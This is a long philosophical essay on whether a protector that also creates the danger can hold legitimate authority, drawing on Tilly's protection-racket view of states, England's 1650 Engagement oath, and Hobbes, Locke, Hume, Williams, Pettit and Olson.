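# Whether a protector that also creates the danger can hold legitimate authority

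## Tilly's comparison of states with protection rackets

In a protection racket, the party that charges for protection is also the source of the danger. A gang tells a shopkeeper that windows on his street tend to get broken, and offers to protect his for a weekly payment. If he pays, his windows stay intact, but the gang members were the only people likely to break them. Few would say that the gang has a right to his money, let alone a right to give him orders.

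Like protection rackets, governments charge for protection and use force on people who would rather not pay. The usual defence is that they protect people from a danger that existed before there were governments. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a common ruler live in fear of one another, and that a ruler's power ends that fear. The American sociologist Charles Tilly doubted that the history of European states fits this picture, and argued that governments often create the dangers from which they protect people. He made this argument first in a University of Michigan working paper, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (1982), and then in a better-known essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985).

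If Tilly was right, his comparison raises the moral question of whether a protector that also creates the danger can hold legitimate authority. He did not try to answer it. Legitimate authority here means a moral right to rule, as opposed to the mere power to rule or other people's belief that one has that right.

### The racketeer and the legitimate protector

In the 1985 essay, Tilly distinguishes racketeers from legitimate protectors by how much control they have over the danger. A racketeer produces the danger and sells protection against it. Someone who provides needed protection but has little control over whether the danger appears is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. By this standard, Tilly says, many governments operate in essentially the same way as racketeers, though with a sanctity that racketeers lack.

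Tilly treats the difference between a legitimate protector and a racketeer as one of degree. A neighbourhood mobster may really be, as he claims, a brothel's best guarantee against trouble from the police. A government runs a racket only "to the extent that" the threats it protects against are imaginary or result from its own activities, so the same government can provide honest protection against floods and run a racket by offering protection in a war it started with its neighbour.

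Whether a protector counts as "legitimate" in Tilly's sense depends on who caused the danger and what price the protector charges, not on whether the people protected agreed to the arrangement. Suppose a man with the only boat in a flood forces people aboard at gunpoint and then bills them. He is not a racketeer by Tilly's definition, because he did not cause the flood, but it is doubtful that he has acquired any right to command his passengers. A protector can therefore lack authority without running a racket. It is harder to say whether a protector who does run a racket can still have authority.

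Tilly sorts a state's uses of violence into four activities, which show how it comes to both create danger and protect people from it. In war making, a ruler removes or weakens rivals outside his territory. In state making, he does the same to rivals inside it. In protection, he does it to the enemies of his clients, who in early modern Europe were mostly landlords, churchmen and the monarch's armed retainers. Extraction, which ranges from plunder through tribute to regular taxation, pays for the other three.

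These activities reinforce one another. A lord who fights well comes to dominate a large area. Fighting costs money, which he extracts from the population, and to do that he has to disarm or buy off the local magnates. Tax offices, police forces and courts develop in the process. In England, the Tudors broke up the great lords' private armies and demolished their fortresses, and in France, Louis XIII's minister Richelieu began doing the same in the 1620s. On Tilly's account, these people wanted to beat their rivals, and none of them was trying to create a national state.

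Protection is only one of the ruler's uses for his army, and the others can undo it. The soldiers who guard a farmer may have drawn the enemy to his field, and the tax that pays for them may threaten his livelihood more than any invader does. Where a population is divided into hostile classes and the ruler sides with one, state making leaves some of the others less protected.

### What the prince's accounts leave out

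The economic historian Frederic Lane had already described governments as sellers of protection in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958). Tilly illustrates Lane's model with made-up figures. A prince needs 50 million pounds for an armed force that will hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line, but he collects 75 million in taxes. Lane calls the difference of 25 million pounds "tribute", the profit of a monopolist in violence. Customers may also gain. Suppose a merchant pays 10 pounds in tax for secure access to world markets, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15. His 5-pound advantage over them is a "protection rent".

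Lane used the model to predict how governments would behave under different owners. If citizens in general controlled the government, its managers would hold down costs and tribute, which would leave the largest rents for people like the merchant. A self-interested monarch would seek the largest tribute. Managers who owned the government would keep costs high by paying themselves well, and take tribute on top of that. Tilly compares these three governments to a Jeffersonian democracy, a petty despotism and a military junta.

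The calculation does not account for where the enemies came from. Suppose that 30 of the prince's 50 million go on fighting a neighbour he provoked. Lane's tribute is still 25 million, since the 30 million count as a cost of production like any other. Yet a prince who had not provoked the neighbour could have kept the same people equally safe for 20 million, so 55 of the 75 million they pay buys no protection from dangers they would have faced anyway. How much the subjects gain depends on the baseline, meaning their situation without the protector. The merchant's 5 pounds may be suspect too, because Lane, as Tilly reports, allowed for governments that win rents for their own merchants by attacking the competition.

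Lane recognized that a fee is hard to tell from plunder. He considered defining payment as what people give for safety from third parties, and plunder as what the government extracts by threatening them itself. He thought this distinction had very limited use, because almost all governments, including those that provide good service, use force against people who refuse to pay. He preferred to reserve "plunder" for demands so heavy that the payer cannot keep meeting them and go on producing. In this sense, a gang that leaves a shop solvent would not be plundering it.

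Lane answered the objection that a forced sale is not a sale by arguing that force is a matter of degree. A household with a single supplier of water, a buyer of food in a famine and a patient with only one hospital within reach may all have to choose between paying and dying, while taxpayers have often had milder alternatives such as flight, riot or smuggling. Tilly thought Lane dismissed the objection to keep his analysis within the economics of the firm. The comparison with a water supplier is fair as long as the supplier has not poisoned the other wells, but a racketeer creates the danger that he charges people to avoid.

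### What Tilly left open

Tilly thought that a portrait of rulers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs fits the last few centuries of European history far better than the idea of a social contract, a market with willing customers, or a society whose shared norms produce a government to match. He did not claim that all authority rests on force, and he allowed that some people may decide that a government's other services outweigh the drawbacks of its monopoly of violence. He also acknowledged that his essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". It condensed an argument that drew on his historical work, especially on France since 1600. The racket comparison is a serious hypothesis about how states grew, but it would have to be checked against individual rulers and wars.

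Tilly calls the question of how racketeer governments acquire authority an old conundrum "of fact and of ethics", and he addresses the factual part. He borrows a definition from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, under which an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions. For example, a judge might uphold a tax collector's demand, or a neighbouring king might return a fugitive. The people under the power usually matter less than the other holders of power. Tilly adds that other authorities are much likelier to confirm the decisions of an authority that controls substantial force, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they want stable surroundings.

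That definition is useful for explaining who stays in power, but it cannot distinguish a racketeer from a rightful ruler. Under it, a gang boss would be as legitimate as any government if the police, the magistrate and the bosses of neighbouring districts all upheld his decisions.

Tilly's history bears on the ethical half of the question because it describes how some racketeers came to answer to the people they taxed. Rulers needed men, food and money. Tilly argues that when ordinary people resisted vigorously, they won guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which constrained later war making and state making. Resistance was more effective when part of the ruling class joined it. The English revolution of 1640, in which the gentry mobilised against Charles I, changed political institutions far more than any of the Tudor rebellions had. Lenders also had some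 leverage. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris for his war against the emperor Charles V, which began a famous series of bonds. The crown's failure to pay on these bonds helped to turn the Parisian bourgeoisie against it in the Fronde, the French civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century.

Rulers who got their armies from abroad never had to make such bargains. Tilly warns that many states that emerged from decolonisation got their military organisation from outside powers. Those powers went on supplying weapons and expertise in return for commodities or alliance, and sometimes guaranteed the states' borders. Such an army is more powerful than any other organisation in the country, and its commanders have strong incentives to seize the state. Tilly writes that the analogy with organised crime is becoming "tragically apt" in these states.

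Tilly doesn't test this on any set of countries, so it remains a conjecture, but the mechanism is clear. A protector who depends on the people he protects has to give them something in return for their cooperation, which they can withdraw. But a concession that people force from a ruler may not give him a right to rule them. If a gang accepts a complaints procedure after a shopkeepers' strike, it becomes easier to live with, but it is still not obvious that anyone owes it obedience.

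### What a protector may claim

Suppose the gang has picked a quarrel with a rival gang, and the rivals are on their way to burn the street. The gang may surely use force to stop them. Because it provoked the attack, it may even have a heavier duty to do so than anyone else. The gang then has a permission to coerce, which means it is morally free to use force for some purpose. This permission does not by itself oblige anyone to obey.

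Now the gang orders every household indoors. The fire gives the residents an excellent reason to go, with or without the order. A duty to obey would require them to do what the gang says because the gang says it, even if the order were somewhat foolish. The gang then forbids the residents to post their own guards. It is claiming exclusive authority, which is the right to forbid others to do what it does itself. This is the boldest of the claims, since the residents' guards might be better and would certainly have started fewer quarrels than the gang has.

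The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws a similar distinction between a state's liberty to rule and its power to impose duties. A state with only the liberty does no wrong when it issues and enforces directives, even if no one has a duty to follow them. A state with the power can create duties, so if it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it. A duty to obey also goes further than a duty not to interfere. Foreign governments should not obstruct a legitimate state's activities, but they do not have to obey its laws. Likewise, the residents may have a duty to keep out of the gang's way while it fights off the arsonists, without having a duty to take its orders.

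Lane's economics offers one argument for having a single protector. Rival suppliers of violence fight one another, so competition tends to make protection more expensive. He suggested that in the age of atomic weapons there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world. This argument does not establish who the protector should be, and it would be odd to choose a party that started the fighting.

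The political philosopher A. John Simmons explains why a state that serves people well can be permissible and still lack authority over them. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) separates two judgements that other philosophers often treat as one. To justify the state is to answer the anarchist, who thinks that no state can be morally acceptable, by showing that some realisable kind of state is permissible on balance and preferable to any feasible life without a state. Legitimacy is a relation between one particular state and one particular person, in which the state has a complex right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on her, to have her comply with them, and to use force if she does not. It depends on their actual dealings, above all on her free and informed consent, so a state can be legitimate over her and not over her neighbour.

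Simmons compares the state with a business, which can be efficient, generous and good for its town without gaining a right to enrol you as a customer and bill you. Doing someone a favour they never asked for does not give you authority over them. He applies the same reasoning to the minimal state of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, which protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing. If an outsider imposed such a state entirely by force, with hardly anyone consenting, it would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its own subjects. Its subjects' loyalty would not give it that right either, because people have often come to feel bound to whoever held irresistible power over them. Keeping people safe is therefore not enough to give a racketeer a right to their obedience, even where the safety is real.

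Followers of Immanuel Kant deny that there is such a gap. On Kant's view, nobody can securely enjoy rights without common laws, and a neighbour who stays outside them injures me merely by living beside me. Everyone therefore has a duty to enter a civil order, and a state's authority does not depend on a history of consent. Simmons objects that this argument does not show why I must obey this state in particular, or why one person's peaceful refusal injures people who already have the security they want. A ruler also cannot use the argument to claim authority based on dangers the ruler creates, because the insecurity Kant reasons from arises when people live side by side without a common law.

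But if legitimacy requires consent, as Simmons holds, then hardly any state is legitimate, because very few people have consented to their state in any clear sense. Most well-run democracies would share the racketeer's failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard also allows someone to refuse consent to a perfectly just state for perverse reasons, or to enjoy its benefits without contributing. Anyone who thinks the racketeer does some special wrong needs a test that considers whether the protector created the danger.

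### Williams's demand and the Helots

The British philosopher Bernard Williams came closest to supplying one in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He takes from Hobbes what he calls the first political question, which is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people need some answer to it before they can settle, or even pose, any other political question. No answer to it is permanent. A state has to solve this problem without becoming part of it. Even Hobbes, who wanted a ruler with absolute power, did not think a reign of terror could count as a solution, since terror was what people were trying to escape.

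Williams derives the basic legitimation demand from this. A ruler must explain to each subject how its power solves the problem of insecurity rather than being part of it, and saying that it has won does not count as an explanation. Williams insists that politics exists to replace the situation in which one group terrorises another, so the demand is part of the idea of a political order and does not depend on a moral theory brought in from outside.

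Williams argues that the demand for justification arises when A not only coerces B but also claims that B would be wrong to fight back, because A is then claiming that his conduct is something other than war. His example of force without such a claim is ancient Sparta. The Spartans kept the Helots, a conquered people who worked the land for them, in a kind of slavery and openly regarded them as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. Williams says the Helots' "revolts" were therefore simply attempts to fight back. This slavery surely violated their rights, but Sparta claimed no authority over them and so had none to justify. If it had told them that they were subjects who owed obedience, and still left them without protection against officials or citizens, it could not have explained why they should not revolt.

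A gang that only threatens people and collects their money is in the same position as Sparta. If it also says that a shopkeeper who refuses to pay is a cheat, and urges his neighbours to shun him, it owes him an explanation of how it makes the street safer. A pure racketeer is the only danger in the street, so he has no such explanation and fails the demand by definition.

Few governments are as pure as that. One that keeps murder down at home while provoking a war abroad is both solving the problem and adding to it, and Williams doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. He says that the considerations behind legitimacy come in degrees, and that a sharp line between legitimate and illegitimate states is artificial and needed only for certain purposes. He also thinks that the standard changes over history, so that a hierarchy can stop being acceptable once people see through the myths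 that supported it. His demand is in one way easier to meet than Simmons's, since a state might have a good explanation for a woman who never agreed to anything. But the ruler also has to explain the source of the danger, and cannot meet the demand through indoctrination. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification of power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance.

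### Four ways of creating a danger

Tilly writes that governments commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of external war, and he also counts threats that result from their other activities. These are quite different kinds of conduct, and what a protector can claim depends a good deal on which kind he has engaged in.

The gang itself is the source of the danger and could end it by leaving the shopkeeper alone. Since it does not need force to protect anyone from this danger, it cannot use the danger to justify force.

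When a ruler provokes a danger, someone else also chooses to act. If a prince raids his neighbour's ports and the neighbour's fleet sets out for revenge, the prince can no longer call the danger off at will, his subjects do need defending, and the neighbour shares the blame for whatever his sailors do to the fishermen on the coast. The prince's permission to coerce then seems strong, but he can obtain it whenever he wants an army or a new tax by raiding another port. Assessing that permission also requires judging what the neighbour would have done if left alone, and the prince is not neutral on that question.

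A danger can also be a by-product of what a protector does for other reasons. Early modern kings often expected their soldiers and sailors to live by preying on civilians. When peace came and the kings dismissed them, Tilly notes, they commonly carried on without royal protection, the soldiers as bandits and the sailors as pirates. Kings did not necessarily want this, and some may have fought the bandits in earnest. But a king who let his soldiers live off the country had saved on their pay, while villagers lost property to the same men both during the war and after it. If creating a danger as a by-product creates an obligation, the protector would seem to owe it to the people he protects.

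A protector may also invent or exaggerate the danger. Tilly mentions the preacher of hellfire, whose parishioners are likely to pay only as far as they believe his predictions. Protection from an invented danger makes nobody safer, so the protector cannot appeal to the benefit he brings, and any agreement to his protection rests on false information. Exaggeration is harder to judge, because part of the fee buys real protection and the subjects seldom know how large a part. Exaggerating a danger can also create a real one. A ruler who overstates a neighbour's hostility may arm against it, and the neighbour, seeing him arm, may become as hostile as he claimed.

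### Consent, benefit and origin

A protector who has created the danger in one of these ways, and who wants more than permission to coerce, has a few possible replies. One is that his subjects agreed to his rule. We then have to ask whether they could have refused, what would have happened if they had, and whether they agreed because of the danger he controlled.

The ruler may say instead that his subjects are better off. This can be true even if he is a robber. The economist Mancur Olson described a "stationary bandit", an armed group that stays in one place and taxes regularly. Because the group gains from its subjects' prosperity, it has a motive to keep other robbers out. But whether subjects are better off depends on what the ruler's protection is compared with, and a ruler who can choose the comparison will choose the chaos that he himself could cause. Even if they are better off on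 an honest comparison, he still has to answer Simmons's point about unsolicited kindness.

A ruler may also concede that his rule began wrongly but claim that it has since become legitimate. Some philosophers doubt that a state's origins matter if it now treats people justly. Those who think origins do matter have to explain what the passage of time could change, and whether it could change anything for a ruler who is still producing the danger.

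## England's loyalty oath of 1650 and consent under threat

In 1650 the English Parliament asked its subjects to sign a promise of loyalty to the new republic. Its army had beaten Charles I in two civil wars, and in December 1648 soldiers shut out the members of the House of Commons who still wanted to negotiate with him. The remaining members put him on trial, had him beheaded in January 1649, and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords that spring. If a subject's promise can give a conqueror the right to rule, this regime should have gained that right over everyone who signed.

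### The promise and its penalties

In October 1649 Parliament set a deadline of 1 January for signing a short promise called the Engagement, and asked for the names of people who refused or neglected to sign. On 2 January 1650, *An Act For Subscribing the Engagement* extended the requirement to all men in England aged eighteen and over. Each had to promise to be "true and faithful to the Commonwealth of England, as it is now Established ...".

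Anyone who held a public post, or drew an income from one, had until 20 February to sign the Engagement. If he didn't, he lost the post, and if he kept taking the income he owed twice its value. Half of this went to whoever had informed on him and half to a fund for wounded soldiers and sailors. Three days after the deadline, Parliament extended it with *An Act for giving a further time for subscribing the Engagement*.

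Under the January Act, men without a post who did not sign faced no fine, but they lost the right to sue in the civil courts. From 20 April a defendant could plead that the plaintiff had not signed, and the judge then had to stop the case until the plaintiff did so, which he could do in the courtroom. Other people could still sue a man who refused. Merchants living abroad could sue over their ships and cargoes without signing, and criminal prosecutions went ahead regardless.

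Suppose a clothier refused to sign, and a customer owed him forty pounds. The customer could keep the money, because the clothier had no lawful way to recover it. Parliament had taken away his defence against customers who might cheat him, and it offered to return that defence if he signed. On a small scale, this resembles the gang's offer to the shopkeeper. But the Act was milder, since the courts could still try a burglar who broke into the clothier's shop.

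In the Act's preamble, Parliament argued that disaffected people were undermining the government, that a new war was likely, and that those who received "benefit and protection" from the government ought to give assurance that they would live peaceably under it. The promise itself asked for more than that. A royalist might sincerely want peace and be willing to leave the government alone, yet still believe that England ought to have a king. Robert Sanderson, a royalist clergyman, advised that a man could sign if he took the words in their weaker sense, as a promise to live quietly. Signatures given on those terms did not show whether the signers thought the government had a right to rule.

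Parliament had also helped to cause the danger described in the preamble. After it executed the king, the Scots proclaimed his son Charles king, and in the summer of 1650 an English army invaded Scotland to forestall an attack. The Scots and the English royalists also made their own choices, so Parliament could not simply end the danger it had provoked.

Nobody can now count how many men signed, because few of the returns survived an order of 1661 to destroy them, as the historian Alex Craven explains in *'For the better uniting of this nation'*. One surviving set from Lancashire shows that officials there were still collecting signatures in April 1651. Oliver Cromwell, by then Lord Protector, repealed the Act in January 1654. In *An Ordinance For Repealing of several Acts*, he and his Council conceded that such promises had proved "burdens and snares to tender Consciences".

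### The case for submitting to the winners

The regime's defenders did not try to show that the people had chosen it. Anthony Ascham's *A Discourse*, published in 1648 and enlarged in 1649, examined what people may lawfully do while governments change hands. Ascham considered a person who lives under an army's full control and cannot settle which side has the better title to rule. If he refuses to pay the army's tax, the soldiers will take his goods anyway and perhaps his life, and his death will not help the rightful ruler. Ascham concluded that he may submit, and may even promise to, without doing wrong.

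The journalist Marchamont Nedham went further. He had edited a royalist newspaper, spent part of 1649 in prison, and then changed sides. In *The Case of the Commonwealth of England, Stated* (1650), he argued that every title to government originates in force, and that a government set up by the winning side is as valid as one everybody has agreed to. He also argued that people who refuse to submit cannot complain if the government stops protecting them, which would make the clothier responsible for the loss of his forty pounds.

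Ascham's reasoning is persuasive, but it only excuses the subject and does not give the ruler any right. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to save his windows does no wrong either. Nedham does try to show that the ruler has a right, but his premise would have supported the Stuarts' claim just as well. If Charles's son had taken London with a Scottish army, everyone who had signed would at once have owed him the loyalty they had promised to the republic. Nedham also treats protection as a service that a government may withhold from people who won't give it allegiance in return. This is hard to accept when the government helped to create the danger.

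### Hobbes on promises made from fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that a frightened subject still gives a conqueror the right to rule. He first denies that fear makes an act unwilling. In the book's second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, he gives the example of a man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink. The man would rather keep them, but he could refuse, and he throws them willingly.

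Hobbes then considers what people owe each other when they have no government. In his fourteenth chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he says that each person has a "right of nature", the liberty to use his own power as he likes to preserve his life. In that condition, a victor who kills his prisoner does him no injustice. A victor who spares the prisoner has therefore given him something, and if the prisoner promises money or service in return, they have made a contract. Hobbes's examples include a ransom and a bad peace that a weak prince accepts from a strong one. He thinks both are binding so long as no law forbids the payment.

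In the twentieth chapter, Hobbes explains that defeat alone creates no duty to obey. A captive in chains may kill his captor and run, because he has promised nothing. He takes on a duty to obey when the victor trusts him with his liberty in return for a promise. Hobbes could therefore agree with Williams that a people do no wrong when they fight back against conquerors who hold them down as enemies, as the Spartans held the Helots.

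Hobbes wrote the last chapter of *Leviathan*, *A Review, and Conclusion*, with the dispute over the Engagement in mind. He says there that a promise to obey can be tacit. A man who was not required to promise expressly, perhaps because he has too little power to matter, still submits if he lives openly under the government's protection. If he lives there secretly, the government may treat him as a spy. If he was abroad during the conquest, he owes nothing until he returns and submits. The victor gains the right to rule when the people submit, "promising Obedience, for Life and Liberty", and their obligation lasts only as long as he can protect them.

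On this view, the men who signed the Engagement owed the republic obedience, and so did a farm labourer who was never asked to sign. A clothier who refused to sign presumably remained an enemy, and Parliament was lenient in only closing the courts to him.

Hobbes also replies to those who say that fear makes a promise void. People who set up a ruler by agreement do so because they fear one another. If promises made from fear did not bind, he argues, no subject of any government would have a duty to obey it.

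Hobbes accepts that a man who saves his life by promising money to a thief has to pay, unless the civil law releases him. In a settled country it usually will, but that law comes from a ruler who is stronger than the thief. Suppose the thief gathers enough men to become the only power in the county. He now controls the courts that could have cancelled the debt. On Hobbes's argument the victim then has to pay, so his obligation depends on whether the thief has become too strong for anyone to punish.

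### Locke on extorted promises

In chapter 16 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagines a robber who breaks into a house, holds a dagger to the owner's throat and makes him seal a deed handing over his estate. Locke thought that the robber gains no title to the estate, however strong he is, and that an unjust conqueror likewise gains no title over people he forces to submit. He compares an extorted promise to a stolen horse. The thief has to give the horse back, and a man who has forced a promise out of me has to release me from it, or I may release myself if he refuses.

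Locke grants a conqueror more rights if his cause is just. Such a conqueror gains power over the lives of the people who fought unjustly against him, and a claim to compensation for his losses, but no power over people who took no part in the war or over the fighters' children. So on Locke's account, even if Parliament had fought a just war against the king, it went too far by imposing the Engagement on farmers who had kept out of the fighting and on eighteen-year-olds who had been about ten when it began.

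Hobbes and Locke disagree about what a victor owes his prisoner before the prisoner promises anything. Hobbes thinks the victor is free to kill him, so sparing him is a benefit, and the victor can ask for something in return. Locke would say that an unjust conqueror already has a duty not to kill the prisoner, and so is demanding something in return for what he already owed him. Anyone who thinks a gang would wrong a shopkeeper by threatening him, even in a town without laws, has to reject Hobbes's premise that the victor was free to kill.

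Locke's view also answers Hobbes's point about fear. When frightened neighbours agree to set up a ruler, each gives up the same power to hurt the others, and nobody gets better terms for being the most frightening. A ransom benefits only the person who made the threat. We can therefore release the robber's victim from his promise without concluding that every agreement made from fear is void.

### Promises to rescuers and to culprits

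Suppose a swimmer is drowning, and a passing boatman offers to pull him out for twenty pounds. The swimmer is terrified and has no other way to survive, but most people would say he should pay afterwards. If the boatman had demanded his house, they might say he owed only a reasonable fee. Now suppose the boatman had pushed him in. The swimmer's fear and the rescue are the same, but he seems to owe nothing. The boatman already had a duty to get him out, so he cannot charge for it.

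A threat can also subordinate its victim to another person, which a natural danger such as drowning at sea does not do. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that this subordination is part of what makes a mugging wrong. If a promise made at gunpoint were binding, the mugger would keep some of his power over the victim after putting the gun away.

Whether consent is valid therefore depends partly on whether the party receiving it also made the threat. A promise to obey a protector can be valid if he found people already in danger but invalid if he put them there, even if they were equally desperate in both cases.

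Blame for a danger is often shared. If the boatman and the swimmer had collided because both were careless, the boatman's claim to a fee would weaken as his share of the blame grew, but he might still have some claim to the cost of the rescue. Parliament likewise shared the blame for the insecurity of the 1640s with Charles, who had also raised armies. A man who signed the Engagement out of gratitude that the fighting had stopped might therefore have owed the government something. But Parliament alone had closed the courts to people who refused to sign, so the clothier who signed to recover his forty pounds was in the position of the swimmer whom the boatman had pushed in.

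### Hume's man aboard the ship

Parliament at least asked people to take the Engagement, whereas Hobbes argued that people submit to a government merely by living openly under it, without being asked. The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this kind of reasoning in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). His targets included Locke, who had allowed that people can consent tacitly to a lawful government by living in its territory.

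Hume imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and, once awake, can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. It would be absurd to say that he consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. Hume thought that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no more choice about leaving his country. Most of the men who stayed in England after 1649 were in much the same position.

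Hume's example shows only that the captain cannot treat the passenger's presence as agreement. The captain may still have authority, since someone has to steer and the passenger may have good reasons to follow orders in a storm. Hume held that the duty of allegiance rests on society's need for government, not on a promise, and that long possession can strengthen a ruler's title. The captain's position is worse if he ordered the kidnapping, because he is then also responsible for the passenger's lack of alternatives.

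### Acceptance that power has produced

Some men who signed the Engagement reluctantly may have come to believe that the republic was legitimate. Their acceptance would then be sincere, but the republic's power might still have produced it. Williams's critical theory principle addresses this problem. He calls the principle sound but admits that it is difficult to decide what counts as having been "produced by" coercive power in the relevant sense.

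A man who signs the republic's loyalty oath in a courtroom so that his lawsuit can continue is plainly responding to a threat. A man who has read only Nedham's defence of the government is harder to classify, since nobody forced him to believe it, but the government paid Nedham and restricted what his opponents could print. A third man accepts the republic because its soldiers have made the road to market safe, so in one sense their power produced his acceptance too. If that were enough to discredit his view, no government could earn its subjects' approval by governing well.

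In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Ugur Aytac (2022) describes a test from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). People with less power imagine asking why they believe what their rulers taught them. If they trust their rulers only because those rulers trained them to, their reasoning is circular. Once they realise this, they have no reason to go on believing what they were taught.

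The man on the road to market passes this test because he can see for himself that the road is safe. But if the soldiers who now guard it used to rob travellers there, he may not know that they were the ones who made it dangerous. A racketeer can therefore win acceptance that seems well founded by hiding his part in creating the danger. To apply the principle to a protector, we have to ask whether people would still accept his rule if they knew where the danger came from.

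Williams wanted the principle to detect domination, meaning rule through mere coercion. Aytac objects that it does not do so reliably. He argues that it tests how people form their beliefs, and that people can form beliefs badly without being dominated. He cites research in social psychology which found that people favour their own group even when the division into groups is minimal, and that attachment to a group can bias their judgement. A state's use of force against outsiders may strengthen its subjects' sense of belonging. If they accept its authority for that reason, its coercive power has produced their acceptance without coercing them. He concludes that the principle should be revised to exclude only acceptance that results from domination.

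A London apprentice might come to support the republic out of pride in Cromwell's victories in Ireland and Scotland. Aytac seems right that this man is biased and that nobody has dominated him into supporting it. But his support would be poor evidence that the republic had a right to rule him. If a ruler could gain authority this way, he would have a reason to start a war, since the war would create both a need for his protection and the loyalty of those he protected. A principle that excludes only domination would not rule this out, so it would need a further rule against relying on support that comes from a danger the ruler created.

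### Dependence on a protector

In *The Logic of Masculinist Protection* (2003), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young compares a state that wages war abroad and expects loyalty at home to a man who protects his wife and children from dangerous outsiders. He may be kind and brave, but those who accept his protection become dependent on him and owe him obedience in return. In her companion essay, *Feminist Reactions to the Contemporary Security Regime* (2003), she argues that this reasoning was used to justify the security measures the United States adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that people under such a regime live in "an oppressive protection racket".

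Young uses the term "protection racket" more broadly than Tilly did. The attacks of 2001 were real, and her objection does not depend on the government having caused them. She is concerned that people who accept protection become subordinate to the protector, which is a problem even when the protector is honest about the danger. Her objection applies more strongly to a protector who has caused the danger, because he can make people dependent on him whenever he chooses.

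The Engagement's preamble explicitly states the exchange that Young criticises, in which people are to give assurances of loyalty because they receive protection. By her reasoning, Parliament should have protected people without requiring their loyalty in return. The clothier should have been able to recover his debt even if he openly called the republic a mistake. Parliament could still have punished him for joining an armed rising, but it could not have denied him protection because he dissented.

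The danger of another war could justify, at most, measures against people who were likely to take up arms. The new government was surrounded by enemies, the fear of war in the act's preamble was reasonable, and the government's fall might have left everyone less safe. But stopping a peaceful man from suing for his debts because he refused the oath did little to prevent a war, and it gave him another reason to want the government gone.

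### Pettit on continuing control

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, argues that even free initial consent would not be enough to make a state legitimate. He draws on a republican tradition in which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in his basic choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave so that he could live in the city, but his master would still dominate him afterward. For the same reason, the benefits a state provides cannot make it legitimate by themselves, since a benevolent dictator could provide them too.

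Pettit also doubts that a right to leave would solve the problem. People who can leave one country may have no other that will take them. Even if every border were open, every state might dominate its members, and people could only choose which state dominated them. Similarly, the man on the ship in Hume's example would not be much freer even if he could move to another ship with an equally powerful captain.

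Pettit argues instead that citizens should share equally in controlling what the state does. In his example, a woman who wants to stop making expensive weekend trips gives her passport to a friend and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she asks for it on a Friday, he refuses. He interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on terms she set. Citizens cannot each set their own terms for the state, so Pettit requires a system of influence that everyone can use equally and that imposes constraints everyone is ready to accept.

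He offers a test of whether such control is strong enough. Every government makes some decisions that a given citizen dislikes. If citizens share control, a person who loses out from a decision about where people may build can regard it as bad luck, and has no reason to resent it as the act of someone who has power over him. The same test applies to a danger that the state has helped to create. A farmer whose barn is burned in a war may regard the loss as a misfortune if he had an equal share in controlling the policy that led to the war, but he has good reason for resentment if a few men chose the war without answering to him.

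Pettit calls a state legitimate when the way it exercises power over its citizens is morally justified. He does not think that this creates a general duty to obey. Citizens of a legitimate state may oppose its laws, and even break them openly and accept the punishment, but they should not try to overthrow the system. Even a ruler who meets Pettit's conditions is therefore owed less obedience under his theory than under Hobbes's.

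The regime of 1650 did not meet Pettit's conditions for legitimacy. England had held no general election since 1640, the army had removed many of the members elected then, and a man who disliked the republic had no fair way to change it. Pettit would require regular elections in which people had equal influence, and courts open to opponents of the government. He would also need to address the regime's origins. He treats the existence of states as an irreversible legacy of history, for which no living person is to blame, but in 1650 people could name the officers who had created the republic a year earlier.

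Equal control gives citizens a way to stop their government from provoking wars, but it gives no such power to the foreigners who would suffer in them. Even if the English had voted freely to invade Scotland, their vote would have had no authority over the Scots.

Giving its own people a real choice would also have endangered the republic. The Parliament elected in 1660, under a franchise that still excluded most of the population, proclaimed Charles's son king within two weeks of meeting.

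## Gangs and militias that govern, and what the protected gain

A ruler whose subjects never freely agreed to obey him can still argue that they live more safely, and perhaps earn more, than they would without him. Nobody can now measure whether this was true in the England of 1650, but economists have measured what armed groups provide and take in eastern Congo and in the Colombian city of Medellín.

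### Why a robber might protect his victims

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts from a puzzle about the Chinese warlords of the 1920s, who taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army against bandits and defeated a large band led by a raider known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the raiders, even though he taxed them continuously and the raiders soon moved on.

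Olson argues that a raider passing through has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next band will take it. People therefore have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit does better by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. Because he gets a share of everything they produce, he loses money when someone kills a farmer and makes money when a new road raises trade. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest" and compares the bandit to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

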